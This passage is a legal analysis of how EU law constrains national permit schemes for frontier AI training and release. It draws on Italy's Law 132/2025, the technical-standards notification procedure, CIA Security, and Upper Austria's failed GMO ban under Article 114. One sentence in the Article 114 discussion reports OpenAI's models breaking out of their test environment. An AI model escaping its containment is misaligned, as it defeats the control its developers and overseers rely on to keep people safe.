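A town that refuses a 40-megawatt data centre because the local grid is full is making an ordinary planning decision, even if the refusal prevents a large training run. But if the town approves a factory with the same power demand in the same place a month later, the data centre's developer can argue that the grid was not the real reason. The Court of Justice also examines whether a state pursues its declared aim consistently.

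Now suppose the town allows the data centre on condition that nobody uses it to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The condition has little to do with noise, land or electricity, because the same chips can use just as much power running models for customers. Although it appears in a planning document, it restricts AI, so the state would have to defend it as a training permit under both the AI Act and the free-movement rules. The state would probably lack published criteria and officials who understood the models.

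The company might not need EU law. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act forbids authorities to use a power for a purpose other than the one it was granted for. A planning officer who refuses a permit for a building because its occupant might create superintelligence is very likely breaking that rule.

Some conditions are harder to classify. A grid operator might give training a lower priority than hospital computers, because a company can pause a training run when electricity is short. This treats one use of AI less favourably, but for a reason that concerns the grid. The condition would be defensible if the operator gave the same low priority to other customers that could safely pause, such as hydrogen plants.

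A mixed motive does not necessarily make a building rule unlawful. For example, a minister might restrict large data centres to save farmland and privately welcome the effect on AI companies. A useful test is whether the rule would still make sense if the building housed weather-forecasting computers. If so, the state has a good case. If the rule makes sense only because of what an AI model might do, the government should write an AI law and defend it openly.

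Authorities can also use existing permits to find out where large training runs are possible. When a company applies for a 30-megawatt connection, officials know to ask it what it plans to train, even though the application does not include that information.

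## How a national law is reviewed: Italy's AI law and Upper Austria's ban on modified crops

A government that writes an AI law openly usually has to show the draft to the European Commission before parliament may adopt it. Italy did this with Law 132 of 2025, which Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law* describes as the first comprehensive national AI legislation enacted by a member state. The law does not create a permit for frontier models, but a permit law would have to go through the same steps.

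### Italy's bill in Brussels

The Italian government presented its bill to the Senate on 20 May 2024, according to the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament. The EU's governments gave the AI Act their final approval the next day. On 2 August, the day after the Act entered into force, Italy notified the bill to the Commission under Directive 2015/1535. The directive requires member states to send the Commission their draft "technical regulations", which are mainly binding rules on products and online services, so that the Commission and the other states can object before the rules obstruct trade.

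Once the Commission receives the notified draft, the state may not adopt the technical regulations in it for three months. The Commission or another member state can extend this standstill period by issuing a *detailed opinion*, a formal statement that the draft may create obstacles in the internal market. The standstill then lasts four months in total for rules on online services and six for rules on products.

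The Commission sent Italy a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814. Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, and Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, date it 4 November 2024, while Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* gives 5 November. The earlier date is probably right, because three months from 2 August ended on a Saturday and 4 November was the following Monday.

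Accounts of what the opinion covered differ too. Burelli, who relies on a parliamentary record, names two articles. One directed public bodies to prefer AI suppliers that kept "critical" data in Italian data centres. The other required broadcasters to mark AI-generated content at the start and end of a programme, and video platforms to let users declare that a clip was made with AI. Hogan Lovells lists many more objections, including some about Italy's own definition of AI models, its limits on low-risk AI in the professions, and the independence of its supervisors. The accounts probably differ because a detailed opinion can formally address only technical regulations, but the Commission can also comment on the rest of a bill.

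The Commission's objection to the labels matters most for a permit law. The AI Act already requires companies to make AI-generated content detectable, and Italy had only added details about how and when, but the Commission still regarded this as overregulation. A release permit would add far more to Chapter V than Italy's labels added to that requirement, so the Commission would very likely object to it.

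### What Italy changed and what it kept

The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2025 without the article on labels. ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial Intelligence Bill* notes that the Senate also replaced Italy's own definitions of AI systems and models with references to those in the AI Act. The bill still gave patients the right to know that a hospital uses AI, but no longer the right to an explanation of the AI's benefits and how it reaches decisions. Article 3(5) of the final law rules out any obligation that goes beyond EU law, and Baker Botts attributes this limit to the Commission's scrutiny.

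Italy did not make every change the Commission asked for. Under the first draft, public bodies were to prefer suppliers with Italian data centres. Now they "may" do so, and the clause covers "strategic" instead of "critical" data. Agrati thinks the clause still favours suppliers by nationality. Italy also kept two government agencies as its supervisors, the digital agency AgID and the cybersecurity agency ACN, although the Commission had asked for independent ones, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025). In July 2025 Agrati still saw a risk that the Commission would take Italy to court.

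Parliament gave its final approval on 17 September, and the law took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Italian Law no. 132/2025* (2025). Under Article 3(1) of the *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025), anyone who researches, tests, develops or uses general-purpose models must respect fundamental rights and principles such as transparency and security. Article 3(5) would probably prevent an Italian authority from turning these principles into a training permit. Parliament would have to pass a new law to require one.

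Agrati and Burelli also criticise Italy for repeating EU rules in national law. The Court of Justice has held since the 1970s that a state may not copy a regulation in a way that hides its EU origin. A permit law should therefore refer to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk rather than restate it. Burelli takes a less strict view of pre-emption than Hogan Lovells, which considers the Act maximum harmonisation. Burelli notes that the Act leaves member states some room, so its harmonisation seems to be neither minimum nor, in the strict sense, maximum.

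### Which permits a government must notify

Under the Court's rulings, a requirement to have equipment approved before sale is a technical regulation, but a requirement that a company hold a licence for its activity normally is not, according to the European Commission's guide *Case-law on Directive (EU) 2015/1535*. Germany, for instance, had to notify its ban on offering games of chance online but not its licensing rules for betting companies.

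A government would have to notify a release permit, because the authority would be approving individual models. Writing the law to cover every form of supply might help under the E-Commerce Directive, but it would not be a safe way to avoid notification. The law might then no longer target online services specifically, but it would still require approval for models that companies sell on a hard drive, which are probably products.

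Training permits are harder to classify. If the authority only checks the company's security and the isolation of its data centre, the permit resembles a company licence, and the government may not have to notify it. If the authority also prescribes how the company must train or test the model, it is regulating a production method that affects the product, and the directive covers such rules. The directive probably does not cover planning limits on data centres. In 2020 the Court held that a minimum distance between wind turbines and homes was not a technical regulation, because companies could still sell and use turbines elsewhere.

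A permit that only the customer needs, such as the operator of a power grid, might also not count as a technical regulation. Belgium required buyers of large fireworks to hold an authorisation, and the Court did not regard this as a technical regulation. But it took a different view of a Flemish rule that let only licensed professionals use weedkillers containing glyphosate, because the rule removed a whole group of buyers and could significantly affect sales. A permit for a few grid operators would be unlikely to affect a frontier model's sales significantly.

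National security would probably not excuse a government from notifying. The Court has repeatedly held that a state's reasons for adopting a rule do not affect the duty to notify, and it has applied the directive even to rules used in criminal proceedings. A state is exempt when it uses a safeguard clause, which allows provisional measures against a danger, but the EU law in question must expressly contain one, and Chapter V has none for models. A state can also skip the standstill in some genuine emergencies, but that would suit an order against a particular model better than a permanent permit scheme.

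### The alarm system that Belgium had not approved

A dispute between Belgian security companies showed what happens when a country does not notify its rules. CIA Security sued two competitors, Signalson and Securitel, for claiming that its alarm system lacked the approval that Belgian law required. The competitors asked the commercial court in Liège to stop CIA Security from selling the system. Belgium had not notified its approval rules to the Commission, and the court asked the Court of Justice whether that affected the case.

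In *CIA Security International SA v Signalson SA and Securitel SPRL* (1996), the Court of Justice held that companies can rely on the duty to notify, and that national courts must refuse to apply a technical regulation that the state has not notified. The directive did not mention this penalty. The Court derived it from the directive's purpose, reasoning that the Commission's control works better if a state cannot enforce a rule it failed to notify. CVCE's *Judgment of the Court of Justice, CIA Security International/Signalson and Securitel* summarises the ruling.

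The same happens if a government notifies its draft but parliament adopts it during the standstill. Amendments can also require a second notification. If a government notifies a permit for models above 10^26 FLOP and parliament then lowers the threshold to 10^25, the permit covers many more models, so the government has to notify it again and wait through another standstill. A change that only relaxes the rules, such as raising the threshold, needs no second notification. A parliament could also pass a framework law with no direct effect on companies and leave the threshold to a ministerial decree, but the minister would then have to notify the decree.

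If a country fails to notify the technical regulations in a law, courts set aside only those regulations, so a fund for AI safety research in the same act would survive. The failure also does not excuse unrelated wrongdoing. For example, a Dutch driver could not avoid a drink-driving charge just because the Netherlands had failed to notify its rules for breathalysers.

### The calendar for a permit law

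Suppose a government notifies a permit law on 1 March 2027. The European Commission's *Mitteilung der Kommission* (2024) shows how the Commission counts the three months: it received an Italian draft on 7 October 2024, and the standstill ran until 8 January 2025. On that method, the dates are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Commission receives the draft |
| 2 June 2027 | The standstill ends if nobody has issued a detailed opinion |
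| 2 July 2027 | It ends after a detailed opinion, if the permit is a rule on online services |
| 2 September 2027 | It ends after a detailed opinion, if the permit is a rule on products |
| 2 March 2028 | It ends if the Commission finds that a pending EU proposal covers the matter |
| 9 May 2028 | The law takes effect, at the pace of Italy's AI law |

The July date may apply to a permit for chatbots and programming interfaces. Italy classified AgID's *Guidelines for the adoption of Artificial Intelligence in public administration* (2026) as rules on online services when it notified them in March 2026. The March 2028 date would matter if the Commission turned von der Leyen's call for pacing frontier AI into a legislative proposal, because the Commission could then make member states wait a full year.

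National parliaments often take longer to pass a bill than the European Commission takes to review it. The standstill on Italy's AI bill ended around December 2024, and the bill passed about nine months later. Another Italian draft followed a similar pattern, according to the Commission's log. The Commission received it in October 2024 and issued a detailed opinion in January 2025. Italy answered in February, but the Commission did not acknowledge the adopted text until October 2025.

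When the standstill ends, the state may adopt its law even if the Commission still objects. The Commission's silence does not make the law compatible with the AI Act, so a company can still challenge a permit law that went through the procedure without any objection.

### The exceptions in Article 114

If the AI Act pre-empts a permit, the state can make a separate request to the Commission for an exception under Article 114. It can apply the law only after the Commission approves the request.

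Paragraph 4 applies to a state that wants to *keep* a law it had before the EU harmonised the area. The state may rely on major needs such as public security or human health, or on the protection of the environment or the working environment. In a 2003 Danish case about food additives, the Court held that such a state does not need new scientific evidence and may assess a known risk more strictly than the EU did.

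Paragraph 5 applies to a state that wants to *introduce* a law after harmonisation, and it is much narrower. The state must have a problem specific to it that arose after the EU adopted its rules. It must also have new scientific evidence relating to the protection of the environment or the working environment, and it cannot rely on public security instead.

Under paragraph 6, the Commission has six months to decide. It checks whether the national law discriminates arbitrarily, disguises a restriction on trade or obstructs the internal market. If it misses the deadline, the state may treat its law as approved. The Commission can extend the deadline by up to six months in a complex case, but not if human health is in danger.

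No member state appears to have had a permit for frontier models when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so a new one would fall under paragraph 5. The state could probably show that something had changed, because OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment two years after the Act and researchers could study what happened. But the evidence would be about computer security, and a general fear of cyberattacks or biological weapons is not a problem specific to one country, since a model that can help to make a weapon is as dangerous in one member state as in another.

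A state might have a stronger case with a study showing that a large training site's cooling systems were draining a rare wetland, since that is an environmental problem and could well be specific to one country. However, the state would not need an exception to deal with it, because the AI Act does not regulate how companies cool their chips.

Paragraph 4 could become useful later. Suppose a state introduces a permit for internal use in 2028, while the Act arguably does not regulate such use, and the EU extends Chapter V to internal models in 2030. The state would then be asking to *keep* an older law, so it could rely on public security and its own view of the risk. A government that expects the EU to legislate therefore has a reason to act first.

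The remaining paragraphs offer a state less. If the Commission grants an exception, paragraph 7 requires it to examine at once whether to propose a change to the EU rules. Paragraph 8 requires the same when a state raises a specific public health problem in a harmonised field. A government worried about engineered viruses could try this without passing any law. Paragraph 9 lets the Commission or another member state take a state directly to the Court if it believes that state is misusing these exceptions. Paragraph 10 requires EU harmonisation laws to include a safeguard clause "in appropriate cases".

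### Upper Austria's ban on modified crops

The Austrian province of Upper Austria tried to use paragraph 5, then part of Article 95, in 2003. Its draft law would have banned planting genetically modified seeds and breeding or releasing genetically modified animals for hunting and fishing. An EU directive already required official consent for each modified organism, based on an assessment of its risks to health and the environment. The province wanted to exclude all of them, including those with consent.

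Austria sent the request to the Commission on 13 March 2003, using as evidence a report on how to create farming areas free of modified organisms. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority to review the report, and on 4 July the authority found no new scientific evidence in it that could justify a ban. The Commission rejected the request on 2 September, eleven days before its deadline, on the grounds that Austria had shown neither new evidence nor a problem specific to Upper Austria. The province had pointed to its many small farms, where modified and ordinary crops would be hard to keep apart, but other member states also have small farms.

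Upper Austria and the Austrian government sued, complaining among other things that the Commission had not let them respond to the food authority's opinion. The Court of First Instance rejected this complaint in *Land Oberoesterreich v Commission* (2005). It reasoned that the state starts the procedure itself and can make its whole case in the request, and that a quick decision is in everyone's interest. A government that asked for an exception for its AI permit would therefore have to put all its evidence into its initial request. The court also rejected a defence of the ban based on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before science is certain.

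On appeal, Upper Austria argued that the lower court had examined only whether the problem was specific to the province and had ignored the other conditions, as Times Higher Education reported. The argument failed because a state must meet every condition. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 13 September 2007, according to UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme. This was four and a half years after the request.

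Upper Austria had the right kind of ground, since its ban was about the environment. A frontier AI permit would not even have that.

### The opt-out of 2015

In March 2015 the EU gave Austria what it had wanted by adopting Directive 2015/412, which lets member states ban the cultivation of modified crops even if the EU has authorised them. The directive's legal basis is Article 114, the same as the AI Act's, so a law that harmonises the internal market can contain an opt-out of this kind.

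A state first asks the company applying for authorisation, through the Commission, to exclude all or part of the state's territory. If the company does not object within 30 days, the authorisation excludes that area. If the company refuses, the state can adopt its own ban for reasons such as land use, farming policy or effects on the local economy. The ban must be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and the state must send the draft to the Commission and wait 75 days before adopting the ban. By autumn 2015, 17 member states, including Austria, had asked to exclude all or nearly all of their territory from the cultivation of modified maize.

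The EU could add a similar clause to Chapter V. A member state might then require a permit for training runs above a certain size on its territory, after giving the Commission notice and time to comment. The Act itself would authorise the permit, which would remove the pre-emption problem, but the state would still have to respect the treaties' rules on free movement.

The comparison with modified crops fits the training and internal use of AI models better than their release. The crop directive covers only cultivation, which happens in a particular field, and a member state that opts out must still let authorised seeds and products circulate. The closest equivalent for AI is what a company does in a data centre on the state's territory. An opt-out for release would let each state close its market to a model, which the EU did not allow even for modified maize.

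An AI opt-out would also have to permit different reasons from the crop opt-out. A state may not justify its crop ban with environmental reasons that conflict with the EU's risk assessment, so it has to give other reasons, such as protecting organic farmers. For frontier AI, the danger of the model is the main reason for requiring a permit. An opt-out would be nearly useless if it excluded this reason, but allowing it would let 27 governments disagree with the AI Office about the same model. The EU might accept a compromise in which states could set security conditions for a site but not reassess the model.

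Such an amendment could take months or years. The Commission proposed the AI omnibus (European Commission, *Omnibus digitale sull'IA*, 2025) in November 2025, and the final text (European Parliament and Council, *Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744*, 2026) is dated 8 July 2026. The crop opt-out took nearly five years from the Commission's proposal. An AI opt-out would probably take closer to five years, since it would return power to the member states just after the omnibus had moved some of it to Brussels.

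### The routes to a judgment

The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a state whose permit law it considers unlawful. It first sends a letter of formal notice, and the state usually has two months to reply. It then sends a reasoned opinion with a similar deadline, and can go to the Court of Justice only after that. Several years often pass between the letter and the judgment. A company can complain to the Commission but cannot force it to act.

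The Commission can move faster. In June 2016 it sent Poland a formal notice about logging in the Białowieża Forest. In July 2017, a week after the Commission sued, the Court ordered Poland to suspend most of the logging, and it ruled on the case in April 2018. The Commission could ask the Court to suspend a permit law in the same way, but would have to show that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. Lost sales alone would probably not be enough, because a state can compensate companies for them.

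The case of a company refused a permit would more likely reach the Court of Justice through a reference from a national court. The Court took about 17 months to answer the Austrian court's questions in *Google Ireland* and about 22 months to answer the Romanian court's in *Star Taxi App*. Those times exclude the national proceedings before and after the reference. If the permit law took effect in May 2028 and a national judge referred a case at the end of that year, the Court would probably answer in the middle or second half of 2030.

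A state that is refused an exception under Article 114 can challenge the refusal in the EU courts. Upper Austria waited 23 months for the first judgment and another 23 for the appeal, and could not lawfully apply its ban in the meantime.

The quickest way to defeat a permit law is to show that the government never notified it to the European Commission. A national judge who finds that the permit is a technical regulation can then set it aside under *CIA Security* without referring a question to the Court of Justice or deciding how far the AI Act pre-empts national law.
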